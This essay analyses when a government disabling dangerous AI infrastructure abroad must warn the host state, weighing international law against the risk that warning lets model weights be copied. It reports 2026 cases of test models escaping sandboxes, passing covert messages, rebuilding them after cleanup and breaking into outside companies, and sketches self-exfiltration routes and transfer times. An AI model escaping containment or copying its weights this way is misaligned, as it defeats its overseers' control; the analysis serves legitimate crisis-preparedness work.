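# Whether and when to warn a host state before disabling AI infrastructure on its territory

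## The decision and the parties to it

A government (the acting state) may come to believe that a dangerous AI system is running in a data centre in another country (the host state), and may decide to stop it there. Before acting, it has to decide whether to tell the host state, and if so, how early and how much. The operator is the company or body that runs the data centre or the AI system in it, and it often answers to a third government, that of its home country.

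A warning can bring help on site, and it lowers the chance that the host state mistakes the action for the start of a war. But it also gives people in the host state, and possibly the AI system, time to move programs elsewhere, copy the system or harden the site.

### The machines and the ways to stop them

AI infrastructure consists of the computers that train and run AI systems and the equipment that keeps them working. Most of it is in data centres. According to *Regulating data centres*, a guide by the law firm Gowling WLG, the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers dedicated facilities that house IT equipment together with its power supply, cooling and security systems. Many data centres are far from their owners. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes sites in both Gulf countries that belong to Amazon's cloud-computing division, Amazon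 Web Services (AWS). It also describes Stargate UAE, a campus planned for Abu Dhabi that would be the largest AI facility outside the United States.

A commercial data centre usually serves many customers at once, so a bank's payment system can run a few metres from an AI model. Each customer's program, together with its data, is called a workload. The model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware anywhere. Switching off a building therefore achieves little if a copy has already left it, and much of the argument about warning concerns this possibility.

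Disabling here means stopping the infrastructure from running the AI system. The mildest way is a remote command, by which the operator's staff halt the model, close accounts or shut servers down. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains that what politicians like to call a kill switch is a company disabling or throttling technical processes, not a physical switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* adds that strong systems can't be shut off at a single point because they run across many computers. A network disconnection leaves the machines on but cuts them off from the outside. A power cut stops everything in the building, including workloads unrelated to the AI system.

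Physical damage comes last, and it has a partial recent precedent. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the UAE, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Amazon's account in Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Banking, payments and delivery apps across the region failed. Outlook Business' *AWS UAE Data Center Hit Amid Iran-Israel War, Regional Services Disrupted* reports that emergency crews cut the power at one site after a fire, and that at least 60 cloud services were disrupted. Iran was fighting a war, not trying to stop a runaway AI system, so the episode is little guide to motives, but it gives some idea of who else loses service when a shared data centre stops.

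Which of these methods a government can use depends on who helps it. The operator can give the remote command. The host state can have people who know the building cut the network or the power while keeping a hospital's machines running. An acting state with no help from either has to break into the computers remotely or use force.

### Why the question has become practical

In 2026 four AI companies disclosed that models under test had broken into outsiders' computers. In the largest case, OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no open internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the incident began in May, when separate instances of its models started leaving each other messages in an internal service for fetching software packages. Later that month they got onto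 the internet through the same service. On 5 July the security team opened an incident, then closed a known route and rebuilt the service, which wiped the messages. By 8 July the models had restored both their message board and their internet access. Between 10 and 12 July, looking for answers to the evaluation, they used leaked credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take over servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

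A state that warns an operator before acting may know more than the operator does. Hugging Face publicly announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI's models had caused it, but OpenAI's own alarm did not go off until 19 July, and its staff connected the two events only on 20 July, four days after the announcement. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its servers by the time the two teams spoke.

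The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. A fourth case, from January 2026, turned up in August. In a later assessment, Anthropic found no concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task, but it did find recklessness. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and in reruns of the episode it stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

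Meta followed in August with a breach that it attributed to a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing company, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Google was next, in September. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, in one case by guessing passwords, and had stopped once it identified the companies as real. Irregular had also run those tests.

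The developers could still stop the models in all of these cases, so none involved an uncontrolled AI system, meaning one that operates outside anyone's control where regaining control is very costly or impossible. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind the July intrusion, and Claude never copied itself out. No government had to consider acting abroad. But the cases do show that current models can get from one organisation's machines into another's without a human directing them there, and that the people responsible may not find out until days or months later. OpenAI, which called its own case a "warning shot", expects many other models, including openly available ones, to have similar capabilities soon. Some of those models will run in places where a government worried about them has no authority.

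Planning for that situation has barely begun. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and cautioned that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers the most developed scheme for the response itself, which it divides into containment and threat neutralisation. Containment arrests the incident by targeting what the system needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and power. Threat neutralisation then removes the system, and has to come before anyone restores service because the danger would otherwise return when the power comes back on.

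Gruetzemacher grades containment by how much infrastructure it disrupts. Class 0 measures stay within a single facility. Class 1 covers the shutdown of computing clusters or whole cloud regions and broad network disruption. Class 2 is the emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power, which could be catastrophic. The damage that justifies each class should be roughly as large as the damage the measure would do. He also distinguishes accidental incidents from adversarial ones. Automatic circuit-breakers suit accidents such as a feedback loop among many AI systems, while deliberate, authorised escalation suits cases in which the system works against the people trying to stop it.

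The scale does not account for national borders. Disabling one data centre counts as Class 0, the mildest grade, but an act that might take a phone call at home could start a crisis in another country. Gruetzemacher acknowledges this gap. He writes that a system that has spread across countries will require "either coordination or unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty", but he leaves the geopolitics aside, including whether to warn the host state.

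### An invented example, and what each party could do with a warning

In this invented case, state A believes that an uncontrolled AI system is running in a data centre in state H. The system's weights take up 1 terabyte, and the site's outward link, at 10 gigabits per second, could send a full copy in about a quarter of an hour if nothing else used it. A hospital and a bank run their own workloads in the same building.

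The example makes state A's task easier by assuming that A knows where the system is. Gruetzemacher warns that containment may have to proceed without an identifiable target. He calls the favourable period for containment the "self-exfiltration window", when a capable system has escaped control but has no backup infrastructure yet and still depends on computers that someone can find. Each hour of warning to the host state leaves A one hour less to act within that window.

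State H has the most options. With a warning, its government could send engineers to the site, move the hospital to backup systems and disable the AI system itself, under its own law. Some UK legislators want their government to have such powers. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, which the Labour MP tabled to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would allow regulations giving ministers a last-resort power to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, in an AI emergency. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords in September 2026. But H could also refuse to act, put guards and air defences around the building, or take a copy of the weights for itself. If H's officials regard the system as a national asset, a warning from a rival may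 only make them more certain of its value.

The operator knows the machines best and could act fastest. Under OpenAI's new emergency procedure, as Axios describes it, staff pause a suspect agent unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A cooperative operator could also point out that A has misread a test. But an operator with a fortune invested in the model has reasons to use the warning time to move the workload to another site or save a copy before the shutdown. It might do so in good faith, as ordinary protection against data loss.

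The operator's home government may have power over the company that A and H lack. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that US congressman Ted Lieu introduced in July, would go further and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Its definition of an incident excludes structured testing, where all the 2026 break-ins began. A company under such an order would have to preserve the weights and, as far as practicable, notify the model's operators and users. The bill does not specify whether this notice comes before or after the shutdown. If it came before, A's discreet request to a friendly government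 would result in a warning to every customer, in H and elsewhere.

Unlike the other parties, the AI system would never be warned on purpose, but it could still learn of the warning. If it can read the operator's email or monitoring data, or notices engineers closing accounts, it could start copying its weights or obstruct the shutdown. Gruetzemacher describes a hypothetical contained system that leaves dormant copies on consumer devices, with a small program to restart them once the emergency measures relax. In a real but much smaller case, OpenAI's clean-up failed to hold, and the models rebuilt their message board within days. If the incident is accidental, the system won't act on a warning, and A only has to consider how people might respond.

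### The dilemma and the five notification schemes

State A therefore has to compare two bad outcomes. If it warns H and the weights are moved, A loses the one location it knew, the system may now run on machines A cannot find, and the hospital and the bank may have suffered an outage for nothing. If A gives no warning, H sees an attack on its territory and does not know who carried it out. H may well suspect a military purpose, since armies also rent commercial computing. Kahn notes that several news organisations reported that the US military used Claude, running on AWS, for intelligence assessments during the strikes on Iran. The hospital gets no time to switch over. A also still needs someone inside the building to check the disks and remove the system, which is hard to ask of a government it has just surprised. International law has notice requirements too, which depend on the kind of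 action A takes and the justification it gives.

A can choose whether to give a warning and, if so, when to give it, whom to tell and what to say. Lead time is the interval between the warning and the start of the disabling action.

| Scheme | What the acting state does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notification | Tells the host state before the action, with enough lead time for it to respond | A calls H's government the day before, and H can prepare the hospital or empty the racks |
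| Partial notification | Tells only some of the parties, or tells them only part of the plan | A tells H's head of government and leaves out the operator, or announces an outage without giving the reason |
| Simultaneous notification | Tells the host state as the action starts, or minutes before | A's ambassador is on the telephone as the outward link goes down |
| After-the-fact notification | Tells the host state once the action is complete or can no longer be frustrated | A explains itself when the AI system has already stopped |
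| No notification | Never tells the host state | H finds a dead data centre and has to work out who did it |

The schemes can overlap. A could give H's prime minister a day's notice, give the hospital an hour's notice of a "power fault", and give the operator none, which combines partial notification with different lead times. After-the-fact notification and silence look identical to H during the action. They differ only in whether A later admits responsibility, and A can postpone that decision until it has seen how H reacts.

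## What international law says about giving notice

No treaty deals with one government switching off an AI system in another's territory, so state A has to work from general rules. Under the rule of sovereignty, A may not exercise its power inside H without H's permission. If it does so anyway, it needs a legal ground that excuses the breach, and the notice it owes H depends on which ground it picks. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out several such grounds in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which it published with a long commentary. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do and accept as binding. Treaties on specific subjects can replace them, as EU law does for cross-border telephone tapping. The main texts are the UN Charter for self-defence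 and the treaties on armed conflict for attacks in wartime.

State A might argue that it needs no legal ground. *The Plea of Necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021) reports that the British government has questioned whether sovereignty is a rule that a cyber operation can break. No other state shared that view, but those that accept the rule disagree about how serious a remote operation's effects must be to breach it. The clearest breaches involve damage, injury or a permanent loss of function. On the British view, a remote command that only halted the AI system might break no rule, and A would then have no duty to notify anyone. H would probably disagree if the same command took a hospital's machines offline.

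If A relies on an excuse, it also has the burden of proving it. A government that decides not to warn should record its reasons at the time, because it may have to defend them later.

### Consent

Under Article 20, A's act is not wrongful if H validly consents to it and A stays within what H agreed to. A cannot ask for consent without giving H some notice. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a state must actually have expressed its consent, and others may not presume it, so A cannot skip the request on the theory that any sensible government would have said yes.

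The rule on timing is less strict, since H can consent beforehand, perhaps in a standing agreement, or while the action is under way. If H approves only afterwards, it gives up its claim against A, but A still acted without permission. A could therefore telephone H as the outward link goes down and get valid consent for whatever it does after H agrees.

A also has to ask someone who can consent on H's behalf. When Belgium sent troops to the Congo in 1960, the question arose whether a regional authority could consent to them or only the central government. A provincial governor or a telecoms regulator in H may have no power to let foreign agents into a data centre's computers. The operator's agreement doesn't replace H's, because Article 20 covers only the consent of states. But the operator can stop its own model, and if it does so willingly, A has probably done nothing in H that needs an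 excuse.

Error, fraud and coercion all invalidate consent, so a partial notification may not secure it. If the host state agrees to a "maintenance outage", it has consented to maintenance, not to a foreign operation against an AI system. The acting state can withhold technical details, but the host has to know roughly what it is permitting.

Tribunals have occasionally inferred consent from conduct. In 1910 a French gendarme in Marseille helped the British recapture Savarkar, an Indian prisoner who had escaped from their ship, and the tribunal held that France had implicitly consented to the arrest. If engineers from H's government helped to cut the power, a tribunal might likewise infer H's consent, though A would be unwise to count on this.

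### Countermeasures need a wrongdoer

A countermeasure is a non-forcible and otherwise unlawful act that an injured state uses to press a wrongdoing state to comply with its obligations. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, discusses a case close to A's. In 2022 two Russian-based criminal groups attacked Costa Rica with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The attack paralysed the country's tax and customs systems and shut doctors out of their patients' records. If a state was responsible for the attack or for failing to stop it, Costa Rica could have tried to disable the servers the attack came from as a countermeasure.

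An injured state may direct a countermeasure only at a state that has broken an international obligation, and a host state has not broken one merely because the AI infrastructure is on its territory. *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper by two European and two Chinese legal scholars, applies this rule to an attack from a hijacked server in a third country. The victim state can take countermeasures against the third country only if that country breached a duty of its own, such as the duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

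The International Court of Justice (ICJ) stated a duty to warn ships of known dangers in a state's waters in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British destroyers, and the court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships.

For state A, the important word is "knowingly". If H's government does not know that an uncontrolled AI system is running in a private data centre, H has probably breached nothing, and A cannot lawfully take countermeasures. Once A has warned H and H has had a reasonable chance to stop the system, continued inaction can become a breach. Notice may therefore be more than a formality before the countermeasure, since without it there may be no wrongdoer to act against. This is little use to A if the system's weights can be moved elsewhere in fifteen minutes. The argument also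 depends on the duty binding states in cyberspace, which the British and Israeli governments, both relaxed about notice, have doubted. A has an easier case if H's own agencies run the AI system, because the system's break-ins may then count as H's acts.

Countermeasures also can't be anticipatory. The European and Chinese scholars agree that they can only respond to a wrongful act that has already happened, and that an imminent one is not enough. If the system in H has so far only alarmed A's analysts, A needs another legal ground for disabling it. But A need not wait for physical damage, because a breach can exist without any. For example, if H had promised by treaty to shut such systems down, its failure to do so could be a breach well before the system caused harm.

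If A is mistaken about the breach, A becomes the wrongdoer, even if it acted in good faith. Attribution can be hard even for those closest to the machines. OpenAI, for example, was slow to recognise its own models' intrusion. A state that is worried but not itself injured is in an even weaker position. Dias finds growing support for countermeasures in the general interest but not yet enough evidence of a right to take them, and Chen and colleagues think it sounder to assume that no such right exists.

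### The notice that Article 52 requires

Suppose H has breached a duty and A wants to respond with a remote command or a network disconnection. (A could not use a drone strike, because countermeasures may not involve force.) Under Article 52 of the International Law Commission's articles, A must call on H to stop the wrongful act and repair the harm, a demand lawyers call the *sommation*. A must also notify H of its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. According to the commentary, countermeasures are exceptional and can have serious consequences, so the other state should first hear the claim and have some opportunity to respond.

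That opportunity has no specified length. A may send the demand and the notice close together or even at the same time. Dias adds that the demand needs no special form: a general public condemnation may be enough, or an earlier UN resolution, provided that it covers the wrongful act. According to Chen and colleagues, the notice need not specify which countermeasures A plans to take. A short diplomatic note could therefore identify the breach and announce countermeasures without mentioning the building, the method or the time. Such a note might not keep the operation secret, however, because people in H who know what is in the building could guess the rest.

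Article 52 allows an injured state to take "such urgent countermeasures as are necessary to preserve its rights" before giving notice of its decision or offering to negotiate. The commentary explains that notice "might frustrate its own purpose", for example because a wrongdoing state that learns of a coming asset freeze can empty its accounts in the injured state's banks within a very short time. The rights that the injured state may preserve this way include the right to take countermeasures.

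Weights are like that money because whoever holds them can move them out of reach before the measure takes effect. The commentary's examples of urgent measures are temporary stay orders and temporary freezes. Cutting the outward link is similar to a freeze, because it keeps the weights where they are and A can reverse it. Wiping the disks is unlike a freeze because it destroys the weights, and A should as far as possible choose measures that allow it to resume its obligations later (Article 49). No court has ruled on anything like this, but the exception seems to fit an unannounced disconnection, followed immediately by notice and an offer of talks, much better than it fits unannounced destruction.

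Article 52 covers only what A owes to H's government. The hospital may also be entitled to a warning, because countermeasures can't justify violating fundamental human rights, and Dias points out that cyber operations against hospitals may affect the rights to life and health. Even if urgency excuses A from telling the ministry, A may still have to find a way for the hospital to switch over safely.

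### Where governments disagree

The urgency exception in Article 52 allows a state to skip the notice and the offer to negotiate. It does not mention the demand, and governments disagree about whether a state may ever skip that too.

The UK takes the most permissive view, that a state does not always have to give prior notice, a term in which it includes the demand. Its examples are a response to a covert cyber intrusion and a countermeasure that depends on covert capabilities, which notice could expose and so make useless. The decision to act without notice must still be necessary and proportionate to the purpose of bringing the wrongdoer back into compliance. Dias counts the United States, Switzerland, Italy and Costa Rica as also having a flexible view of the demand.

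Israel denies that there is an absolute duty to notify the responsible state before a cyber countermeasure. It argues that cyber events can move extremely fast and that the other side may thwart an action it expects. In a trade dispute, by contrast, a warning lets the wrongdoer reconsider but not block the measure. A's problem, disabling a data centre, is much more like the cyber case. But Dias classes Israel with France, the Netherlands and several Nordic states, whose statements expressly waive only the notice, not the demand.

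The Czech Republic's *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* (2024) closely follows the text of Article 52. The injured state must call on the responsible state to comply, and it may omit the notice of countermeasures and the offer to negotiate only in urgent cases. It doesn't have to disclose its evidence, but it must first attribute the wrongful act to the responsible state with sufficient certainty.

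Chen and colleagues, a European team and a Chinese team writing for themselves and not for their governments, agree that the demand is still required in urgent cases. The European team would excuse prior notice where it would defeat the purpose of the measure, for instance by revealing sensitive methods, provided that the state gives notice afterwards and ends the measure once the urgency has passed. The Chinese team wants notice during the measure or promptly after it. It reasons that a countermeasure is supposed to make the wrongdoer change its conduct, which can't happen if the wrongdoer never notices it. It would also require the injured state to try to settle the dispute first in all circumstances, because it considers negotiation possible even in an emergency.

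The evidence so far suggests that the stricter view of the demand is the better statement of the law. In 1992 Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, then the International Law Commission's rapporteur on the subject, reviewed past practice and found that states nearly always made a demand first, even in urgent cases. When they froze assets without one, the dispute was usually already open and the two sides had exchanged accusations. Dias concludes that the demand remains a condition and that changing this would take more state practice. Dias is more lenient than the text on notice of countermeasures, and would allow notice after the measure, even without urgency, if prior notice would defeat the measure's purpose and a peaceful settlement remains possible.

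The practical effect for A depends on how far its dispute with H has progressed. If they have argued about the AI system for weeks, A has probably already made its demand. If they have never discussed it, A's first message would be both the legally required demand and the tip-off. Under the stricter view, A's best option is probably to act immediately after the demand, as an earlier draft of Article 52 would have allowed in urgent cases.

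### Necessity and the "only way"

The plea of necessity excuses a breach that was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. It suits A's problem better than countermeasures do. As Arimatsu and Schmitt explain, it does not require that H did anything wrong, or even that A knows who is behind the threat, and A can invoke it before the harm occurs. They describe a private group that attacks one state from the territory of another state that is unable to stop it. The host has breached no duty, so the victim cannot take countermeasures, but it may still be able to act against the group by pleading necessity. An AI system that nobody controls could create much the same situation.

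Article 25, which defines the plea, contains no rule on notice, but notice bears on its requirement that the act be the "only way" to protect the interest at stake. A loses the plea if it had another lawful means, even a costlier or less convenient one, and the International Law Commission counts cooperation with other states among those means. The obvious way to cooperate is to ask H to shut the machines down itself, which H could do lawfully. If A never asked, it will struggle to show that its own operation was the only way.

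A can answer that a request that lets the system escape is not a real alternative. If a message to H's ministry would reach the operator within minutes, and the operator or the system would then start copying the weights, asking would bring about the peril that A wants to prevent. But A would have to prove this with the evidence reasonably available at the time, and it is not the sole judge of whether it has succeeded. General distrust of H would not be enough. The Czech Republic likewise limits the plea to cases with "no other real possibility" of dealing with the peril. This standard seems to me hard to meet against a friendly host with a competent emergency service, and easier to meet against a host that has protected the same operator before.

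The imminence requirement is less of an obstacle. The ICJ has accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain enough, and Arimatsu and Schmitt infer that a state may sometimes act early if it won't get another chance to prevent the harm. A capable system that still depends on one known building could give A such a chance.

The nearest precedent is the *Torrey Canyon* oil spill. In March 1967 the Liberian tanker ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and the British government bombed it to burn the remaining oil after several other attempts had failed. The government offered no legal justification but stressed the extreme danger and the failure of all other means, and no state protested. For later spills, a 1969 treaty requires a coastal state to consult the ship's flag state before intervening, except in extreme urgency, and to report promptly what it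 did. However, the British lost little by trying other things first, because nobody could move the *Torrey Canyon* or copy its cargo.

Necessity excuses only what is strictly necessary, so whether it excuses a failure to give notice has to be judged at each step. A may have had no time to ask H before cutting the outward link. Once the link is down and the weights are held in place, A may well have time to ask before anyone wipes the disks, and if so, necessity would no longer excuse its failure to ask.

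The action also must not seriously impair an essential interest of H. The Dutch government, which Arimatsu and Schmitt quote, counts the banking system as an essential interest, and the care of hospital patients is surely another. An hour's warning to the hospital and the bank could keep the damage within that limit. Even if the plea succeeds, A may still have to compensate H for material losses. A can't use the plea if it contributed substantially to the emergency, for example by letting the system escape from one of its laboratories. The plea also isn't meant to excuse the use of force, which has its own rules.

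### Self-defence

Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state may use force in response to an armed attack. This is a very high threshold for most AI incidents, because the ICJ reserves the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. Arimatsu and Schmitt found that no state had yet relied on self-defence to answer a hostile cyber operation. Whether an AI system with no state or armed group behind it could commit an armed attack is an open question.

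The UN Charter does not require a state to give warning before defending itself. But force must be necessary, and that is hard to show if asking the host could have removed the threat. On 20 September 2001, 17 days before the United States began bombing Afghanistan, President Bush publicly demanded that the Taliban hand over al-Qaeda's leaders and close its camps.

The United States and some other governments have built a broader doctrine on this practice. They hold that a state may use force against a non-state group in another country if that country is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat. In a 2012 study of the doctrine, the American legal scholar Ashley Deeks concluded that the victim state should normally ask the host to act and give it adequate time to do so, unless the host is colluding with the group or might tip it off. That exception resembles A's worry about the weights.

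The "unwilling or unable" doctrine remains disputed. States including Brazil and Mexico have criticised it, and the ICJ showed discomfort in 2004 and 2005 with self-defence against groups that have no clear link to a state. Critics fear that the acting state will decide for itself that the host is unwilling, sometimes without asking. Before striking Islamic State in Syria in 2014, the United States told Syria's UN ambassador that it intended to act, but did not request permission or give targets or times. It then described Syria to the UN as unwilling or unable to stop the group.

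A has a firmer duty to give notice after the action, because Article 51 requires a state to report measures of self-defence to the Security Council immediately. A report made after the action doesn't take away A's surprise, but it reaches H and usually the public. A therefore can't claim self-defence and also plan never to admit what it did. In its *Nicaragua* judgment of 1986, the ICJ treated the lack of a report as a possible sign that the state did not believe it was acting in self-defence.

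### Attacks within an armed conflict

Humanitarian law governs how A carries out the attack if A and H are already at war or if A's strike starts a war. On the prevailing view, it applies from the first use of armed force between two states, so A could not avoid it by calling a missile strike an AI safety measure.

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires "effective advance warning" of attacks that may affect the civilian population, "unless circumstances do not permit". Most lawyers regard the duty as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty. The duty protects the people whom the attack may harm, such as night-shift workers in the building and perhaps patients who depend on its computers, so telling the host state's defence ministry is not enough if the ministry does not pass the warning on.

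In April 1999, NATO bombed the Serbian state television building in Belgrade, killing 16 people. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal found that NATO had a duty to warn civilians even if Yugoslav officials knew the attack was coming. It added that the Yugoslav authorities might share responsibility for the deaths if they knew and did not evacuate the building.

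The exception mainly covers attacks that depend on surprise. A could argue that a warning would let the weights escape, but in the example the outward link could carry little more than a third of the file in five minutes. If A cuts the link first, it can telephone the building and give people longer to leave before the strike, because the strike depends much less on surprise than the disconnection does.

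The plea of necessity doesn't widen the exception. According to *necessity defence*, an entry in the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross, humanitarian law is designed for emergencies and allows the plea only where it explicitly provides for it. Even after a warning, a data centre is a lawful target only if it is a military objective, a question that also arises over Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf. Lawyers disagree about whether disconnecting the network without damaging anything is an "attack" that requires a warning.

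Applied to the invented case, the rules come out as follows.

| Ground | Notice required | Exception | What state A would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | A request that H's government actually accepts, before or during the action | None; later approval only waives H's claim | Reach someone with authority in H and describe the operation honestly |
| Countermeasure | A demand to comply, notice of the decision and an offer to negotiate | Urgency lifts the notice and the offer; the UK and a few others would sometimes lift the demand too | Show that H knowingly let the system harm A, send a short demand, cut the link, then offer talks |
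| Necessity | None in the text, but the "only way" test normally means asking H first | Asking would itself bring about the peril | Prove that the weights would probably have left, and ask H before taking any step that can wait |
| Self-defence | In practice, a request that H deal with the threat; afterwards, an immediate report to the Security Council | H is unwilling or unable to act, or might tip off the target (disputed); none for the report | Show that the system's actions amount to an armed attack, and accept that the operation will become known |
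| Attack in an armed conflict | Effective advance warning to civilians whom the attack may affect | Circumstances do not permit it, as when success depends on surprise | Cut the link, warn the building and the hospital, and strike only if the site is a military objective |

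## What a warning gives away

The law often allows state A to warn H late, briefly or without details, so A needs to know what people in H could do with each extra hour of warning. It should estimate separately how long they would need to copy the weights, move the workload and harden the site. Copying can take minutes, moving the workload usually takes hours or days, and hardening can take anywhere from a few minutes to several years.

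Each estimate begins by subtracting the delay from the notice period. H's officials have to read A's message, find the operator and explain what they want, and the operator has to decide how to respond. If A gives an hour's notice and all this takes 50 minutes, the operator has ten minutes left to save anything. A doesn't control the delay and shouldn't count on a long one, since one official who phones a friend at the operator could cut it to almost nothing.

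### Copying the weights

Engineers measure files in bytes and network links in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits. The time a copy takes is therefore

transfer time in seconds = 8 × file size in bytes ÷ link speed in bits per second.

A one-terabyte file is 8 trillion bits. A link of 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second carries it in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes, and a link of 100 gigabits per second carries it in 80 seconds. If the operator has capped outward traffic at 100 megabits (100 million bits) per second, the file takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

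| File size | At 100 megabits per second | At 10 gigabits per second | At 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 terabytes | 11 hours | 7 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 27 minutes | 160 seconds |

These are minimum times, because links rarely sustain their full speed, other customers share them, and the receiving machine may be slower than the link. But an operator in a hurry can pause the other traffic, so A should plan with the minimum.

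The file size depends on how many parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) the model has and how many bytes each one takes up, commonly one or two. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, or about 0.7 terabytes at one byte each. Kimi K2, which another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released in July 2025, has a trillion, or about 1 terabyte. The file in the invented case is therefore a realistic size for a large model that anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, which may be considerably larger.

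An operator can also shrink the file before sending it. Rounding each parameter to half a byte usually reduces quality only slightly, and it would shrink a trillion-parameter model to 0.5 terabytes, which would take about seven minutes to send over the 10-gigabit link. A should therefore calculate the transfer time for the smallest version that would still be dangerous.

Caps on outward traffic exist, but no leading developer appears to have published a figure for its own. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it announced that it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, because a file that large then takes longer to steal. It did not disclose the rate. The 100 megabits per second in the table is an assumption, though not an absurd one, since it carries roughly two million words of plain text per second, which might be enough for a site that only serves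 a chatbot. It would be far too low for a site that sends out video or large datasets, so in the invented case the operator would have to cap the AI machines separately and leave the hospital and the bank uncapped.

How much a short warning gives away depends heavily on the cap. On the open 10-gigabit link, one usable hour is enough to send four complete copies. Under the cap, an hour is enough to send 45 gigabytes, less than 5% of the file, which is too little to run the model. A full day is too long in either case, because even the capped copy would finish with almost two hours to spare. Before A decides whether to give H thirty minutes or sixty, it should find out how fast the AI machines can send data.

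A cap on the network doesn't stop someone from carrying the file out on a portable drive. A drive that writes a gigabyte per second can copy the whole terabyte in about 17 minutes. This requires someone in the building with access to the machines. The operator's staff have that access, and H's government can obtain it. Cutting the outward link before giving the warning stops copying over the network but not onto a drive.

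### Weights that are already elsewhere

If the weights are already public, A loses little when a warning gives the operator time to copy them. Once thousands of people have downloaded an openly released model, nobody gains much by saving one more copy. The same is true if the operator has a backup at another site or a thief has already taken the file. Disabling the data centre may still be worthwhile because it stops this particular system from acting, but keeping the action secret no longer protects the weights.

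The exception is whatever the operator has added to a public model. The running system may have its own notes, passwords it has collected, and the results of further training. Developers can store those results in a separate file of perhaps 500 megabytes, which would cross the 10-gigabit link in less than half a second and the capped one in 40 seconds. If the danger lies in the additions rather than the public model, A has to calculate the transfer time from this smaller size, and even a very short warning is long enough to save them.

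A may not know whether a copy of the weights exists. Traffic records can help a little. If the AI machines have sent out only 300 gigabytes since the weights arrived, nobody has sent out a full copy of a 1-terabyte file over the network, although a compressed one might just fit. A site with no cap on outbound traffic can exceed that volume within minutes of ordinary business, so the check is useful mainly at capped sites. The operator would know about its own backups, but A can hardly ask without alerting it.

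### Moving workloads: the Gulf strikes of 2026

Moving a workload means finding free machines elsewhere, installing the programs and data, redirecting users and checking that everything works. Iran's strikes on AWS give some idea of how long this takes when companies have to hurry.

Cloud companies plan for the loss of a data centre. AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones, physically separate but within 100 kilometres of each other, and other data centres can normally take over when one fails (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). On 1 March 2026 Iran struck the UAE region without warning. AWS's status page, quoted by 404 Media, recorded that "objects" struck one zone at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, mid-afternoon in Dubai. (*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, puts the strikes before sunrise, possibly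 because of a mix-up over time zones.) According to Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the UAE region lost two of its three zones at once, so the usual recovery plans failed.

AWS told customers on 2 March to move important data out of the UAE region, The Stack reported, and soon extended the advice to workloads anywhere in the Middle East. AWS did not confirm that drones were responsible until nearly 36 hours after it first reported the disruption. Some customers moved without waiting for an explanation. Careem, a Dubai ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its operations to other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). Careem reported that its services were fully operational by Tuesday 3 March. The business news site EnterpriseAM was also back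 online within days, but its staff had to restore missing data by hand from their own computers.

Others could not move at all. Christian points out that Gulf laws often require banks, healthcare providers and government agencies to keep their data in the country, so they had to wait even though foreign regions were available. The hospital in the invented case could have the same problem. Even ample warning might not help it unless H's government suspended the rule or the hospital had a second site in the country.

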